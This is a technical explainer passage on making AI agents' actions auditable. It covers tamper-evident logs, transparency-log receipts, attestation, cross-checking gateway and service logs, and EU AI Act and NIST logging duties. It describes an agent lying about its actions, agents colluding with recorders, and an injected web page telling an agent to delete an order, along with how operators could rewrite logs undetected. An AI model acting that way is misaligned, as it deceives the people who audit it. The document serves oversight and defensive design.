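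### Hash chains

With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same hash. In a hash chain, the gateway hashes each entry together with the hash before it. Here are three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| | Entry | Input to the hash function | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:05, R1, GET order 4690 | Entry 1 | `a91c` |
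| 2 | 14:03:07, R3, DELETE order 4711 | `a91c` and entry 2 | `5e07` |
| 3 | 14:03:09, R2, GET order 4702 | `5e07` and entry 3 | `d2b8` |

Suppose an employee changes "R3" to "R1" in entry 2. The hash of `a91c` and the new text is `730f`, which doesn't match the stored `5e07`. If the employee replaces `5e07` with `730f`, entry 2 passes the check but entry 3 fails, because `730f` and the text of entry 3 hash to `1c46` instead of `d2b8`. To hide the change, the employee must also replace that hash and every hash after it.

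A program can do this in seconds. The hash function isn't secret, so anyone who can write to the log can produce a new, valid chain. The change can be detected only if someone else has a copy of an original hash, from entry 2 or later, that the employee can't alter. If an auditor received `d2b8` at 14:04, for example, the rewritten chain won't contain it. The auditor's copy would also reveal that entry 3 had been removed, which the chain alone would not, since the first two entries remain valid without it. A call that the gateway never logged leaves no break in the chain.

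### Signed entries

If the gateway signs each log entry with a private key, an intruder who can access the stored log but not the key can't change an entry without invalidating its signature.

The operator has the key, or can tell the gateway to use it, so the operator can sign a new version of entry 2 and destroy the old one. Signing constrains the operator only after somebody else has received a signed copy, because the operator then can't plausibly deny having written it. A signature proves only that the key's holder signed the entry, so if the gateway wrote "R2" because of the wrong login, the signature is still valid even though the name is wrong.

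### Receipts from a transparency log

A transparency log is a register whose keeper can add records but can't change or remove them without detection. The gateway submits a signed entry, or just the entry's hash, and receives a receipt. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a general architecture for such logs. The IETF published it as a Proposed Standard in June.

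In a common design, the log hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains, which it signs. With four records A, B, C and D, the receipt for C contains the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone with C can use these to recompute the root. A receipt from a log of a million records needs only about 20 hashes. If the log's keeper later changed C, the new root would not match the receipt.

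*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses transparency logs so that once the log has issued a receipt for a record, the operator can't deny that the record existed with that content. The receipt doesn't establish that the content was true, that the operator registered every record, or that the record was unchanged before registration. If the gateway submitted its entries once an hour, on the hour, the operator would have almost 57 minutes to rewrite the entry for 14:03:07.

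A dishonest log operator could also show different roots to different readers. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore don't consider a single transparency log sufficient when it might be compromised. They would register records with several logs and check that the logs agree.

The standard for the interface that programs use to submit records is not as far along. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists it as approved but still with the editors.

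### Attestation of the logging software

Attestation provides evidence of which software wrote the record. In hardware-based attestation, a security chip in the gateway's machine receives a hash of each program as it starts and signs the collected values with a key that ordinary software can't read. A verifier compares these values with those for approved software and issues a result, which the gateway attaches to its log entries. An outsider can then tell that the approved version was running when the gateway logged the DELETE, rather than one modified to omit R3's calls.

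Approved software can still record the wrong run if two runs share a login or the software has a fault. An auditor should also ask what kind of attestation a record has, because Kühlewind and Birkholz use the word for a range of assurances. The range starts with a program signing its own statement, which gives no independent information about the program.

| Technique | Is the log complete? | Was the entry true? | Has anyone altered it? | Can an outsider check? |
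|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | No | No | Shows changes if someone else has a later hash | Only with that hash |
| Signed entry | No | No | Shows changes by anyone without the key | Yes: who signed, and what |
| Transparency-log receipt | No | No | Shows changes after registration | Yes |
| Hardware attestation | No | Indirect support: approved software was running | No | Yes, if they trust the chip's maker and the verifier |

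None of them can reveal a call that the gateway never logged. For that, an auditor needs a record from another party.

### Comparing the gateway's log with the service's

Suppose the order service gives an auditor its list of orders deleted through the operator's account between 14:00 and 14:10, and the operator provides the gateway's list for the same account:

| Order | Gateway's log | Service's log |
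|---|---|---|
| 4709 | 14:01:52, R1, succeeded | 14:01:52 |
| 4711 | 14:03:07, R3, succeeded | 14:03:07 |
| 4712 | No entry | 14:05:30 |
| 4713 | 14:08:16, R2, succeeded | No entry |

Order 4712 suggests that an entry is missing from the gateway's log. The operator may have removed it, or the gateway may have failed to write it. Someone might also have used the account's key without going through the gateway, in which case the service would probably have logged a different source address. Order 4713 suggests that the gateway's log contains an invented entry, although the service may have lost its own record. If the gateway had logged no response for 4713, the most likely explanation would be that the request never reached the service.

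Both logs contain three deletions, so an auditor who compared only the totals would have noticed nothing. Checking a random sample of entries can also miss a discrepancy. If 1% of the service's entries had no counterpart at the gateway, a random check of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. But if the operator had hidden one deletion among 10,000 entries, the same check would have only a 3% chance of finding it. An auditor who suspects concealment should compare every deletion.

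When the logs disagree, the service's log may be the wrong one. The service may have lost order 4712 through a fault of its own, and the company running it may prefer to blame an agent. A recording of the encrypted traffic wouldn't show which log is right, because both ends share the TLS keys that protect the data, and either could have made up the content. If the gateway signs its requests, including the method, path and time, the service can present a signed DELETE request that it could not have produced itself. For order 4713, the operator would need a response signed by the service.

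The service's log entry confirms that a DELETE for order 4711 arrived at 14:03:07. But the name "R3" appears only in the operator's records, so even when the two logs agree, the service's log doesn't confirm that R3 sent the request.

### A recorder separate from the agent

In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, the user's software, the agent and the service keep separate records so that an auditor can make this kind of comparison. They first published it in May 2026 and revised it in September, adding an example in which a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

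The draft defines four types of record:

| Type | What it captures | Example for order 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, model responses, approvals, refusals | Chen asks R3 for a refund |
| Action | An operation, at the point where it took effect | The DELETE at 14:03:07 |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | R3 lets a sub-agent delete this order until 14:30 |
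| Authorization transition | A change in what the agent may do | Chen approves deletion, so R3 may now delete as well as read |

The delegation records must keep earlier parties in their original order, so that a sub-agent can't remove R3 from the chain.

The argument for a separate recorder is that an auditor investigating an agent can't also rely on it as the trusted source about itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's own records are useful for monitoring, but argue that these records alone can't prevent a later denial from convincing a third party. In their design, a service independent of the agent converts what it observes into records, signs them with its own key and registers them with a transparency log. They also allow the agent's host to do the recording, but warn that the agent and recorder could then collude, which they would counter by registering the records externally.

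The draft is less clear about who writes the action record. In one place it assigns action records to the agent. In another it calls for them to come from the point where the action took effect, with services logging the request as they observed it, not as the agent reported it. The difference matters for order 4711 because an entry by R3 that it deleted the order is R3's own account, while the service's entry records what the service observed.

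A gateway meets part of the requirement. It is separate from R3, so R3 can't edit its log, but the same operator usually runs both. The gateway therefore protects against a lying agent much better than against a lying operator. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't help if everyone who keeps records colludes. The September version also lets each agent keep its own store of records and send copies to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over the connection they already use. They say this requires more trust in each party than an outside store would. But once the agents have exchanged copies, neither side can change its version without contradicting the other's.

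The draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless renewed. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a meeting to form a working group on the subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Neither the draft nor the request names any software that implements the architecture. Under open-source projects, the request lists only "logging frameworks like OpenTelemetry" as a possibility still to be determined. Parts of the design, such as the transparency-log standard, exist independently of the draft.

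### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex III), and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). An agent that handles shop orders probably falls into neither group.

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The start and end of a use come closest to identifying a run, but they don't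 connect it to a request.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out a matching duty for the companies that provide the systems. Both articles cover logs that the AI system generates and don't mention gateways, so the duty may not extend to a separate proxy's log, and keeping that log may not fulfil it.

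These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards may eventually specify in more detail what a log should contain. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards has appeared, and it covers quality management.

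The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Federal agencies select their controls from it, and many companies use it voluntarily. Control AU-3 requires an audit record to establish what happened, when and where, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things associated with it. An operator could argue that a shared service account satisfies the identity requirement. AU-10, on non-repudiation, is stricter and requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed an action. R3 working for Chen closely fits the description of such a process. But the organisation chooses which actions AU-10 covers, and NIST includes the control only in its baseline for high-impact systems.

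None of these rules explicitly requires a link from an external action to a single agent run or originating request. An operator could choose to cover every deletion an agent makes under AU-10, and would then need records that distinguish R3 from R2. An operator that met only the AI Act's explicit requirements could have six months of logs and still be unable to tell R3 from R2.

### Retention and data protection

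The logs that best explain an agent's action are also the most intrusive. R3's prompts may contain Chen's messages, a customer's address and the contents of any documents R3 opened. Under the amended AI Act, EU data protection law still applies to such data. It requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules, but Articles 19 and 26 both make an exception where data protection law provides otherwise.

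A six-month retention period can also be too short. If a user created R3's nightly clean-up task in January and R3 deleted the wrong order in September, the log would no longer contain the user's instruction. The operator needs to keep that instruction as long as the schedule runs, and for some time afterwards.

A sensible compromise is to store prompts and tool outputs separately, restrict access to them and delete them sooner than the records that link each call to its run. Those records contain the run, request identifier, time, method, path and result, which take little space and reveal less than a prompt does. If a complaint arrived after the prompts and tool outputs were deleted, the operator could still trace the DELETE to R3 and Chen's request, but it could no longer see whether R3 had retrieved a web page with an instruction to delete the order, or rerun the decision without that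 page.

Public transparency logs need particular care, because an operator can't withdraw what it has registered. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future specifications to let operators register only a hash of a conversation and keep the text elsewhere. But a plain hash of a short entry gives little protection. Someone who guesses that the entry records the deletion of a four-digit order number can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the entry before hashing prevents this. If the operator later deletes both the text and the random value, the chain still passes its checks, but nobody can use the hash left in the log to test guesses about the content.

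Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registration still reveals that something happened at a particular time. An operator can reduce what is revealed by combining each minute's entries into one hash tree and registering only its root. At 40 calls a second and two entries per call, each tree would hold 4,800 entries, and proving that one of them belongs to it would take at most 13 further hashes. The operator would have no more than about a minute to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

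Deleting content early can harm the people it describes. If Chen asked for a refund and R3 deleted the order instead, the stored prompt may be Chen's best defence. Surapani and colleagues say a trustworthy system needs traceability, limits set by what a person delegated, and the ability to contest an action afterwards. In their review of 89 sources, they found few documented deployments that reliably offered all three from end to end.

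An operator should therefore be able to suspend deletion of a single run's logs as soon as someone disputes what the agent did. The law may also require the operator to keep them, because the amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to retain data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. The Office can also fine those companies for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
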